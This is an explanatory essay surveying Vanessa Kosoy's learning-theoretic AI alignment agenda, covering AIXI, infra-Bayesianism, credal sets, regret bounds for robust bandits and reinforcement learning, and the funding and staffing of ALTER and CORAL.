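# Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment agenda, 2023 to 2025

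## The agenda, its 2023 restatement and the people behind it

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician in Israel, created the programme and still leads it. She wants to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and she takes most of her tools from learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data and how fast. She argues that such a theory would let researchers model an AI and its surroundings and prove that the AI is aligned in that model. She first set out the programme in a 2018 post and restated it in April 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a long survey of its open problems and the research directions that might solve them.

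Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked in software for years, mostly on computer vision and partly at her own startup, before she turned to AI alignment. As she told Will Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023), she came across papers on artificial general intelligence by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter and liked the mathematics. Later she found LessWrong, a forum where people were discussing whether such machines would be dangerous. The danger came to seem real to her when she expressed it mathematically. If you model an agent as an optimiser and its values as a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes), the function can be anything, and nothing in the formalism makes the agent care about people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on this risk, began to fund her research, and support from the Long-Term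 Future Fund, a grantmaker, let her work on it full time.

Kosoy defines an agent as any system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. This includes humans and hypothetical aliens as well as AIs. Many AI systems are not agents in this sense, but she thinks catastrophic AIs would be, as would any AI strong enough to protect people from them.

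### AIXI and the five problems

Her starting point is AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfect agent. The agent acts in an unknown world and receives observations and rewards. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world, and before it has observed anything, it gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, formalizes Occam's razor by giving simpler explanations more initial weight. As observations come in, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and at every step it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under the current weights.

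If AIXI's assumptions hold, arguably no agent does better. Kosoy told Petillo that it would also be very unsafe, because somebody would still have to give it the right utility function. Her five key problems concern gaps that arise even before the choice of utility function.

AIXI is uncomputable because some of the programs in its prior never halt, and no algorithm can determine which. Limiting the programs' resources typically makes the agent computable but still too slow to be practical. Fast learning algorithms exist for some kinds of environment, but those are too simple to describe the real world.

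AIXI's optimality is also only an average over a huge ensemble of possible worlds, and we live in one world. Kosoy wants what statisticians call a frequentist guarantee: whichever hypothesis is true, the agent's behaviour converges to the best behaviour for that hypothesis. The usual form is a bound on regret, the reward a learner loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start. Such bounds are surprisingly hard to get. Suppose the agent has to type a secret password of n binary digits to earn any reward, and a wrong entry merely sends it back to the beginning. It takes roughly n bits to describe this world and roughly n steps to get from one end of it to the other, so it looks easy on both counts, yet the agent will need something like 2ⁿ steps to hit on the password. A bound that grows only modestly with a world's complexity and size must therefore be false, even where no mistake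 is irreversible. (Worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to fit exactly are a further difficulty, and the reason for infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy developed with Alex Appel.)

AIXI's utility depends on what it observes, but people care about things they will never observe, such as how many people have malaria. Kosoy argues against scoring each observation by the expected value of the hidden quantity given that observation, because an expectation averages over many possible universes, and a guarantee about that average need not hold for the real quantity in the real universe. A more serious problem is that two agents observe different things, so there are no common terms in which to call their preferences aligned.

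A subtler fault, which she calls "Cartesian privilege", is that an agent like AIXI in effect puts itself at the centre of the universe. It treats a hypothesis as simple if a short program connects its actions to its observations. Physicists instead call a theory simple when the equations for its particles or fields are short, and those same laws would be very complicated if written as equations for the colours of points on somebody's retina.

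The last problem is how to recognise an existing agent and infer its goals. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an intelligence score for any policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), which is essentially its expected reward across computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. But the score depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and no theorem limits how much that choice matters. It also depends on a reward fixed in advance. Inferring goals from behaviour has a worse problem, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Armstrong and Mindermann have argued from this kind of reasoning that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. Kosoy argues that it can. Physicalist Superimitation, her informal proposal for an aligned AI, depends on her being right, because it has the machine work out its user's goals.

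### From 2018 to 2023

Kosoy says the spirit of the agenda hardly changed between the 2018 and 2023 posts. She still stood behind most of the earlier post's philosophy and saw no need to repeat it, but the agenda had more results and research directions, and her priorities had shifted slightly. The growth began early, and in *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship* she was already telling would-be collaborators that more problems were ready to work on than the original essay listed. She wrote the 2023 post partly because infra-Bayesianism had become so prominent that people mistook it for the whole agenda. She also renamed PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation, and "Turing RL", her model of an agent that can run programs and learn from their outputs, to the metacognitive agent.

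Kosoy also used the 2023 post to recruit researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme helps little. Kosoy replied that her programme had many problems people could work on in parallel, and said she would put considerable effort into bringing in more researchers.

### Why theory at all

Her main reason is the one about proof, and she compares it to cryptography. Cryptographers can seldom prove outright that a code is unbreakable, so they prove that breaking it would require solving a mathematical problem that everyone has good reason to think is hard. Only that assumption is then left to worry about. Kosoy wants the same for alignment, or failing that, precise conjectures with strong evidence behind them. The alternative is a chain of heuristic steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an unstated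 assumption. She concedes that a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is his birthday, and that somebody would have to check the assumptions against the actual machine. The difficulty would remain, but in explicit assumptions that people can examine. The comparison is weakest here, because a cryptographer's assumptions are mostly about mathematics, while an alignment theorem might, as Kosoy herself says, depend on assumptions from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology, which are much harder to state precisely.

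She has two more reasons. One is that experiments alone are a poor guide to new scales and new algorithms, because a trend can hold for years and then break at a transition that nobody could predict without a theory. The other is that a theory improves informal thinking even when nobody calculates with it, much as the concepts of heat, work and entropy help an engineer design better engines.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain the focus on learning theory in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. They describe a universe with several agents, some of which (the AIs) are trying to act in the interests of others (their users). None of the agents fully knows the others' goals or behaviour, or the state of the universe, so they have to learn. Kosoy and Pathak add that current results in learning theory are probably not enough to solve the problem.

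People often ask Kosoy what some abstract subproblem has to do with alignment. She answers with a dilemma about any aspect of agency that we don't understand. If an AI lacks it, the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity. If an AI has it, we don't fully understand how the AI works, and we will probably fail to align it because alignment is a small target. The argument is neat, but it makes every fundamental question about agency relevant and doesn't help us decide which to answer first, which is a problem if time is short. It also assumes that a gap in our understanding will usually be large enough to make alignment fail. Someone who thinks alignment is a broader target, or that we don't need superhuman AI to defend us, can reject it.

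Critics also object that AIXI maximises expected utility, whereas humans have no utility function. They cite the many experiments in which people choose inconsistently. Kosoy finds this "deeply unconvincing". She suspects that much of the research would not replicate, but her better point is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and change it once they learn about it (unless it is too minor to be worth the effort). She would therefore rather treat the inconsistencies as constraints on computation or information, as errors that vanish in the relevant limit, or as noise outside the person's reasoning. This works well for slips, but less well for choices that people still defend after someone explains the inconsistency.

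She regards theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which derive expected utility from a few natural axioms, as evidence for it rather than proof. She finds stronger evidence in how much good theory people have built on it, from control theory to game theory. She thinks a useful objection would have to offer a better alternative or identify a concrete problem that expected utility cannot handle. Infra-Bayesianism itself departs from expected utility in this way, though one can recast it as an expected-utility game against an adversary.

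### Too late, or beside the point?

MIRI spent most of its history on foundational mathematics of this kind, then turned to outreach and policy because its people had come to believe that there was no time left to develop the theory. Kosoy continued to work on the theory, and in December 2023 she told Petillo that she expected "multiple decades" before AI posed an existential risk. Independently of that estimate, she argued that if policy succeeds, it only delays dangerous AI, and that theory is the best use of the extra time. She made the same case in 2025, when she called the agenda the "last best chance" of solving the technical problem.

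The argument is reasonable, but it depends on having enough time. If dangerous AI is near and governments fail to delay it, a mostly unwritten theory won't help. Kosoy's estimate is now three years old, and AI has advanced very fast since then. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she was "fairly optimistic" that the programme would lead to a solution but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time. She thought progress per hour of work had been pretty good and no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour, but most of the work still lay ahead.

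Another worry is that the theory will not apply to the AI that companies build. Those systems use deep learning, i.e. large neural networks, and Kosoy has not focused on it because nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works. She suspects that networks such as transformers may already be learning something close to the prior she is looking for. But she gives that question low priority, partly because academics are working on it anyway and partly because a breakthrough might make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe.

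She described three ways the work could still matter:

- Somebody develops a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and researchers join it to the theory of agents.
- The theory leads to new algorithms that replace deep learning and that people understand from the start.
- Researchers prove things about idealised toy algorithms and design practical systems by analogy, in the way that deep Q-learning is modelled on plain Q-learning, an older method with a proper theory.

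Each option has a drawback. Joining the two theories depends on a result that Kosoy's programme is mostly leaving to others. New algorithms would have to compete with deep learning on performance. Analogy looks the most feasible, but it would not provide a proof, which was the main attraction. Experiments might help show which option is workable. In 2023 Kosoy said she planned to have an experimental group work closely with her but had not got around to it. She saw the shortage of theorists as the real bottleneck.

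### ALTER, CORAL and the search for researchers

She first tried to fix the shortage through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli research and advocacy organisation. David Manheim began founding it in 2021, and Manheim (2022) reported in *ALTER Israel* that it had launched with funding by June 2022. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page lists Kosoy as a member of ALTER's executive board and a research associate at MIRI. ALTER (2023) listed support for her agenda as one of its projects, and the EA Forum page *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* records 316,900 dollars from Lightspeed Grants for learning-theoretic work.

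In September 2022 ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda before 1 October 2023. An entry needed a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected definition with an array of natural properties. Kosoy would choose three finalists and judges would score them, with the winner needing at least 12 points out of 16. She held the contest mainly to find people to hire. In more than a year it drew one submission, which did not merit the prize.

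Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes functional analysis, category theory, computational complexity and a good deal of reinforcement learning theory, all of which comes before her own papers. This casts doubt on the claim that many people could take up the work in parallel. The problems may well be ready, but few people are prepared to work on them.

Training has gone somewhat better. Kosoy mentored scholars in the Winter 2022 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with alignment researchers, and one of them later took a long-term position working on the agenda. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS*, she announced a second round for Winter 2023 and said the war had indefinitely delayed a plan to bring interns to Israel. Her video lectures appeared in October 2024. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) then proposed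 her own summer programme for two to four people, with a stipend, a mathematics test for applicants and a two-week workshop. Interest was "modest", and she asked readers what had held them back. She eventually dropped the plan for lack of funding and pointed people to the fellowship run by PIBBSS, another training organisation. She invited applications to that fellowship again in January 2026.

By 2025 she and Appel also had their own group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $140,000 for CORAL and $82,000 for ALTER, out of about $34 million for the whole round. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy put the group's spending over the past year at about $400,000. The money came from the Survival and Flourishing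 Fund, the British research agency ARIA and a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, as well as from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid Kosoy directly. So MIRI was still funding some of the theory after its own turn to policy.

The appeal sought a third researcher's salary and costs for about a year, and it raised nothing. It also shows that the priorities had settled on how learners can exploit a world made of parts, on metacognitive agents, and on situations with several agents, where infra-Bayesianism serves as a tool.

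CORAL did find another researcher, Vinayak Pathak. He had commented under the 2025 mentorship post, asking to see the list of projects before he worked on an application. In October 2026 he and Kosoy published their paper on robust bandits, a learning problem that comes from infra-Bayesianism. The paper lists his affiliation as CORAL and hers as both CORAL and the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa. They call it "a small step" towards the efficient learning algorithms that alignment may need.

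## Infra-Bayesianism and what has been proved with it

A Bayesian learner such as AIXI starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it considers. If one of the hypotheses is exactly true, the learner's predictions will eventually match what happens, at least while it keeps to the same policy. An agent in the physical world can't count on having a true hypothesis. The world is far bigger than the agent and contains the agent itself and others like it, so any hypothesis the agent could compute will leave something out. Learning theorists call a problem like this nonrealizable. There is also a logical obstacle, because an agent that could predict its own behaviour perfectly could do the opposite of what it predicted.

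*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory post from CORAL, quotes Kosoy's claim that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". This belief is false, but the agents are certain of it because all their hypotheses can be computed with few resources.

How much a wrong assumption harms a learner depends on the environment. For example, a learner might assume that a coin has a fixed, unknown bias and, after h heads in n flips, give heads a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) on the next flip. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it takes longer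 to correct itself each time.

Low regret inside the class also guarantees nothing outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) shows this with a contrived policy. The agent has a good action and a bad one, and under all its hypotheses an observation depends only on the latest action and on chance. The policy is to take the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to take the good one forever once the pattern breaks. The policy has low regret because the pattern will break very soon under every hypothesis in the class. In a world where the pattern never breaks, the agent takes the bad action forever. If alternating worlds are added to the class, the same problem arises with some other pattern.

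In a comment on the CORAL post, Pathak asked whether a learner has to be able to compute the truth. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns the size of either its largest clique (a set of points that are all connected to each other) or its largest independent set (a set of points with no connections between them). Both are infeasible to compute in general. But the learner can ask about a graph of n points in which everything is connected, and if the answer is n, the function is the one for cliques. Kosoy agreed with the example but thought it contrived. A learner may not need to simulate the truth to identify it, but somebody still has to include the truth in the class of hypotheses, and she finds it extremely implausible that anybody could write down a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

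The usual response to nonrealizability is agnostic learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a fixed set. In supervised learning, where the task is to predict labels from examples, this is often possible in principle, although it can take far more computation than realizable learning. Kosoy and Pathak note, however, that in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of its choice, agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This makes agnostic learning hopeless when the set is large. In reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations, it usually needs an infeasible amount of data.

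Another fix is to accept a bound with an extra error term that grows with the distance between the real world and the closest model. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that such bounds typically need the model to be nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only within some region.

### Credal sets and maximin

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be incomplete. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but it can at best describe the people around it with a set of distributions, and the people's behaviour may depend on what the robot did to them earlier.

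Formally, a hypothesis M assigns to every action a a credal set M(a), which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The expected value of a quantity f under a credal set Ψ is the worst one available:

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

If the reward for action a and outcome o is r(a, o), then the reward that M guarantees for a is

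f^M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)]

The maximin rule is to choose the action with the highest f^M(a). Regret over T rounds compares the learner with somebody who knew M from the start and followed this rule:

Regret = max over θ of ( T · max_a f^M(a) − E_θ[total reward] )

Here θ ranges over all environments whose distributions stay inside M's credal sets. The distribution can change every round, depending on everything that has happened so far.

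For example, suppose option A has a mean reward anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and option B has a mean reward of exactly 0.5. The worst-case mean is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the maximin choice is B, and regret over 1,000 rounds is measured against a total reward of 500. If A in fact yields 0.9 every round, an agent that always chooses B has zero regret by this measure, even though it could have earned 900 by always choosing A. Its ordinary regret would be 400.

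Planning for the worst case helps against an opponent, as an example in the CORAL post shows. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions and offers a bet on the answer. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and refusing costs nothing. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the right answer, so either bet looks favourable and he accepts. But Omega can predict his bets and choose a question he would get wrong, unless he would be right on both, which has probability 1/4. He therefore loses with probability 3/4, for an average loss of about 48 cents a round. Ingrid's credal set includes every way in which Omega's choice of question might be correlated with the answers. In the worst case, either bet loses money on average, so she declines. To avoid the loss, Bob would have to believe that his bets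 somehow change the answers.

### Updating, and Newcomb's problem

Statisticians and economists have long studied credal sets and their main difficulty, which is how to update them on new information. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, can make an agent abandon its own plan.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win a prize of 1. Otherwise you learn only that it isn't yellow, and you win the prize if you correctly guess whether it is red or blue. Planning to say "blue" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix, while planning to say "red" guarantees only 1/3, so you plan to say "blue". Suppose you then learn that the ball is not yellow. If you update the distribution for each possible mix separately, the probability of blue lies anywhere from 0 to 2/3 and that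 of red from 1/3 to 1, so under maximin you switch to red.

Kosoy and Appel's generalisation of credal sets, the infradistribution, avoids this. Each member of the set is a distribution, possibly scaled down, plus a constant. When the agent rules something out, it keeps the original weights of the remaining outcomes and adds what it expected to earn from the rest to the constant. If the share of yellow balls is y, saying "blue" is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, and saying "red" is worth 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 at worst, so the agent sticks to its plan. The drawback is that its beliefs now depend partly on what it stood to gain in cases that never happened.

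This part of the theory is difficult. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which opens the original account, now has a note advising newcomers to start elsewhere, partly because its notation is obsolete. The bandit papers below require only one concept from the theory, credal sets.

The other reason for the theory is that an environment may predict the agent. AXRP (2021), a podcast interview with Kosoy, introduced infra-Bayesianism as an answer to both this problem and nonrealizability. The standard case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it foresees that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it foresees that you will also take a second box containing $1,000. The usual causal reasoning is to take both boxes because their contents are already fixed, but people who reason this way leave with $1,000.

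In infra-Bayesianism the problem becomes a law, a hypothesis that assigns a credal set of possible histories to each policy. The law allows either prediction, but it gives infinite reward to any history in which the prediction turns out wrong. Maximin looks only at the worst case, so those histories drop out. A policy of taking one box then has a worst case of $1,000,000, a policy of taking both has a worst case of $1,000, and the agent takes one. (In a later version, the wrong histories simply get no weight, and the infinite reward isn't needed.)

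Some readers thought that this merely wrote the desired answer into the problem, and that one could just as well cross out the wrong predictions by hand. Kosoy replied that the real test is learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner manages Newcomb's original problem, but it can fail to reach the best reward in an arbitrary repeated game of this type. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it under a condition called pseudocausality, which requires that what happens does not depend on what the agent would do in situations that the law gives zero probability.

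A version with transparent boxes violates the condition. In this version, the predictor fills the big box only if you would leave the small one after seeing the big one full, so someone who would take both never sees the big box full. Infra-Bayesianism can fail here, though adding a little randomness to the predictor fixes this. Kosoy is inclined to accept the failure. A learner that observes something its hypothesis rules out has to drop the hypothesis, and she doubts that any learner could do this and also behave as the transparent version requires. Her reply answers the charge of circularity fairly well, but it makes the case for the theory depend on what infra-Bayesian agents can learn, and how fast.

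### The regret bounds

The basic results concern learnability, which means that an agent that lives long enough can bring its average regret arbitrarily close to zero. In a robust bandit, each option has an unknown credal set of outcomes, and every class of robust bandits is learnable. In Matolcsi's short proof, the agent mostly plays the option with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Whatever the adversary does, the option with the best guarantee averages at least that guarantee in the long run, so the agent never settles on an option that averages less. Kosoy proved learnability for worlds with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can always get from any state to any other. This condition excludes traps, which are changes the agent cannot undo.

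These results don't show how long the agent needs. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gave the first detailed answer for robust bandits, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the work in 2025. Her algorithm adapts UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. If an option is worse than it looks, the agent soon finds out, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

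In Kosoy's version, the agent considers the hypotheses that the data have not excluded, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the best option under it. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. For a large class of problems with a roughly linear structure, regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average regret per round falls to a tenth. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have the same rate.

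Appel and Kosoy then looked for a theory that covers many kinds of problem at once. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. A good learner should choose actions that either earn a lot or tell it something. The dangerous hypotheses are those that predict nearly the same observations as the agent's current beliefs, because acting won't tell them apart. The coefficient is the worst regret among these lookalikes, when the agent randomises its actions to make that regret as small as possible. If M̄ is the current belief and p the distribution over actions, it is

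min over p of max over M of ( max_a f^M(a) − E_p[f^M(a)] ), subject to E_p[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε²

where D is a distance between probability distributions and ε sets how close a lookalike has to be.

Closeness between credal sets is one-sided, because a vague hypothesis permits everything a precise one permits and can therefore match it, but the precise one can't match the vague one. So Appel and Kosoy replaced D with a distance that is near zero whenever the first set lies almost inside the second. They also softened the cutoff at ε and measured regret against the rewards that the agent currently expects. The resulting algorithm forms an estimate every round and draws its action from the best p for that estimate. The estimator was harder to build, because one that simply averages past outcomes can overestimate rewards forever. They designed one that works like a prediction market instead.

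They applied this to reinforcement learning in episodes, where an adversary has some freedom over what happens after each action. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, their regret bound is H√(S³AT), leaving out constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). For H = 10, S = 10, A = 5 and a million episodes, the new formula gives about 0.7 million and the old one about 3.7 million. If each step can earn at most 1, the maximum total reward is 10 million, so the formulas give losses of up to 7% and 37% of that maximum.

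The improvement depends on having few states, however. The new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. In the example, this threshold is 50 episodes, but with 100 states instead of 10 it would be 500 million. For robust linear bandits, regret now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than its square.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds determine which classes can be learned with regret growing as some power of T below 1, but they are not tight enough to determine the best power. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could achieve √T regret in the episodic problem. The inefficiency leaves a serious gap in a theory about agents smaller than their world, because an agent with limited computing power can't use a guarantee that only an impractical algorithm achieves.

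Kosoy and Pathak began work on this in October 2026. In their version of robust linear bandits, options are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connects the chosen option to the average outcome. The adversary may use any distribution whose average satisfies the equations. The learner doesn't know the equations, so it keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of option and outcome it has seen evidence for. It plays the option with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, repeats it for a while, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. Every enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log T of them in T rounds. Between enlargements, the learner does roughly as well as the worst case it calculated for its chosen option.

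If the learner plays each option for a fixed number of rounds, regret grows as T^(2/3). If it takes all outcomes into account and moves on as soon as the evidence against its current ellipsoid is strong enough, regret grows as √T, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to √T, working from the authors' notes.

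Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient learner exists under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. This happens if you replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), replace the ball of options with a general polytope, or allow slightly more complicated equations. In these cases, finding the best option is hard even when you know the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a case where finding the best option is easy if you know the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard. One exception is a finite list of options, for which Exp3, an old algorithm for adversarial bandits, already gives √T regret in polynomial time.

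### Is maximin too pessimistic?

One objection to planning for the worst case is that nobody plans for, say, having a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst case only within each hypothesis. One of its many hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. It therefore ends up assuming the worst only about what it cannot learn.

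Appel and Kosoy give a theorem-like version of this reply. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some vaguer than others, and an algorithm with low regret on all of them will earn at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. Suppose again that option A really pays 0.9. If the class contains only the vague hypothesis, the agent is guaranteed only 0.5 per round. Adding the hypothesis that A's mean is between 0.8 and 0.9 raises the guarantee to about 0.8, so always choosing option B is no longer good enough. The agent is therefore more pessimistic when its hypothesis class is cruder.

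Matolcsi also found, more strangely, that the regret bound can allow an agent to repeat a mistake it has already learned to avoid. For example, an agent might learn that a hot stove burns its hand, and then have good luck that none of its hypotheses explain, such as the rain stopping and finding a coin. Its total reward is now well above the worst case from which regret is counted, so it could touch the stove again and still satisfy the bound. Kosoy first replied that the agent would be exploring, as early chemists did when they played with dangerous substances. Matolcsi pointed out that this agent had already explored the stove many times. Kosoy then conceded that the bound doesn't forbid touching it, but said that a natural algorithm such as UCB would have no reason to, unless some plausible hypothesis recommended it. She proposed a stricter requirement to rule the behaviour out, found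 that it made no sense as stated, and tentatively suggested that a sufficiently open-minded agent may have to touch the stove now and then.

I think Matolcsi has the stronger argument in this exchange, as far as the theorems go. An algorithm may well behave sensibly, but the programme aims to prove that it will.

One possible repair is to add hypotheses such as that the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most x. Matolcsi doubts that this works. If the average covers a fixed number of turns, a long enough run of bad luck refutes the hypothesis even when the overall average loss is at most x. If it covers the agent's whole life, the agent might have to spend half its life testing the hypothesis, so learnability fails.

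In 2023 he judged the provable guarantees "pretty weak" overall, though he thought it plausible that the theory was getting closer to the real problem. He also gave an example where infra-Bayesianism does better than the classical theory. An agent sees a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. It loses 2 points for each 1 and 1 point for each bad action. No finite-state hypothesis describes the sequence exactly, so a classical learner may have low regret and still take the bad action forever on this sequence.

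An infra-Bayesian learner's hypothesis class can include the partial law "positions divisible by 4 or 9 are 0, and anything may happen at the others". Under this law an adversary could put a 1 at two thirds of all positions, while the square-free pattern has 1s at about 61%. The adversary gives up about 0.12 points per turn by keeping to the pattern and gains 1 by provoking the bad action. A policy with that weakness would therefore have high regret under the law, so a low-regret learner can't have it. But a robust-bandit learner can still fall for the simple alternating pattern, because there the adversary has to give up one point per turn to gain one. The class has to contain a law that fits the pattern closely enough, and nobody has shown how detailed such laws must be for realistic worlds.

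It is still fair to ask whether the framework adds much to standard theory, even after the recent papers. Exp3 already handles a finite list of options, and the earlier bound for the episodic problem came from research on learning in games. Kosoy objects that running Exp3 over whole policies is blind trial and error, whereas an intelligent agent should exploit regularities in its world. The linear results do exploit regularities, and Appel and Kosoy's general theory improved on bounds that others had obtained for special cases. These results go further than the theory did in 2023, but they concern rates of learning in small formal problems.

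Another question is why the rule should be maximin. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from natural axioms about preferences. Kosoy has looked for further support in learnability. A rule that weighs the best case against the worst is also learnable, but she showed that it reduces to ordinary maximin with a modified credal set. Some other combinations are not learnable in general. If maximin and its close relatives were the only interesting learnable rules, that would be a new kind of argument for them, but whether they are is an open problem.

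In 2025 she also conjectured a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which would characterise the choices that a maximin agent can make. harfe, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, found a counterexample to the first wording, using a family of credal sets in which each contains the one before. The largest set met the conjecture's condition, but it can't be the agent's only best choice, because adding possibilities never improves a worst case. harfe suggested that the conjecture might hold if the chosen set also had to contain no smaller available set.

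## Limited computation, irreversible mistakes and several agents

The bounds in the previous section mostly concern an agent in a small world that it can't permanently damage. A realistic world has far too many states to list, allows irreversible mistakes, and contains other agents that are also learning. Kosoy's Manifund appeal sets three priorities that address these difficulties respectively: compositional learning, metacognitive agents and multi-agency.

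### Building large models from parts

Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them after each action. If the process has no special structure, the time needed to find the best policy and the data needed to learn the process both grow with the number of states. A world of 100 objects with 10 possible states each has 10¹⁰⁰ states. A practical learner therefore has to exploit regularities, such as parts of the world that don't affect each other or processes that are much faster than others.

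In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposed looking for a "frugal" language that builds descriptions of worlds out of smaller descriptions. The language should be rich enough to describe the real world, and shorter descriptions should get more weight, as they do in AIXI. Finding a nearly optimal policy for a description should take time polynomial in its length. If there are no traps, a fast algorithm should also be able to learn which description is true. Capping the resources of AIXI's programs doesn't achieve this, and Kosoy suggests this may be because the cap is unrelated to how the parts of a program fit together.

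One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, has two operations. The first combines parts that don't interact and needn't be synchronized. The second nests a fast process inside a slow one, as steering is nested inside a journey. The optimal policy takes only polynomial time to compute, so planning is feasible even when the number of states is astronomical. The nesting also suggests a definition of instrumental values, the things an agent wants only because they help it get something else. But the planning result assumes that the model is already known. Regret bounds for learning such a model were only planned in 2023, and at the end of 2024 the work by Kosoy's MATS scholars on this language was still an unpublished draft.

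Another candidate, string machines, uses diagrams from category theory to build automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and keep track of a state. An automaton can have a short description but a huge number of states. For instance, a deterministic automaton needs 1,024 states to check the simple rule "the tenth symbol from the end is 1". Existing algorithms for learning automata slow down as the number of states grows, and Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, wanted a measure of complexity that reflects the description instead. The original framework had no natural way to bound running time or to stop the output from growing exponentially with the input. They introduced "filtered" machines in a post about the project to deal with both problems. Kosoy had also listed algorithms for planning and learning with string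 machines as future work.

A learner that builds its model one part at a time also needs a notion of a partial model. Infra-Bayesianism provides one, but under maximin, the agent's reward function determines whatever the model leaves open. Kosoy thought incremental learning shouldn't depend so strongly on the reward, so *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) leaves out rewards and actions and studies only prediction.

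Her example is a car whose driver is unpredictable. The laws of physics and the car's design don't determine what the car will do next, but they do limit it. If the car is at rest, it may stay there or pull away, but it can only accelerate so fast. The learner sees the car's motion so far, x, and predicts a set of possible next positions, α. The true hypothesis h* allows the set h*(x), and the car then moves to y. The prediction is correct if

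y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The prediction has to include what happens and exclude everything the true hypothesis rules out. Predicting "anything at all" is a mistake, and so is predicting that the car will stay put when it pulls away. The learner doesn't have to find all of h*(x), the set of outcomes the true hypothesis allows, because the driver might never do some of the things the car can do.

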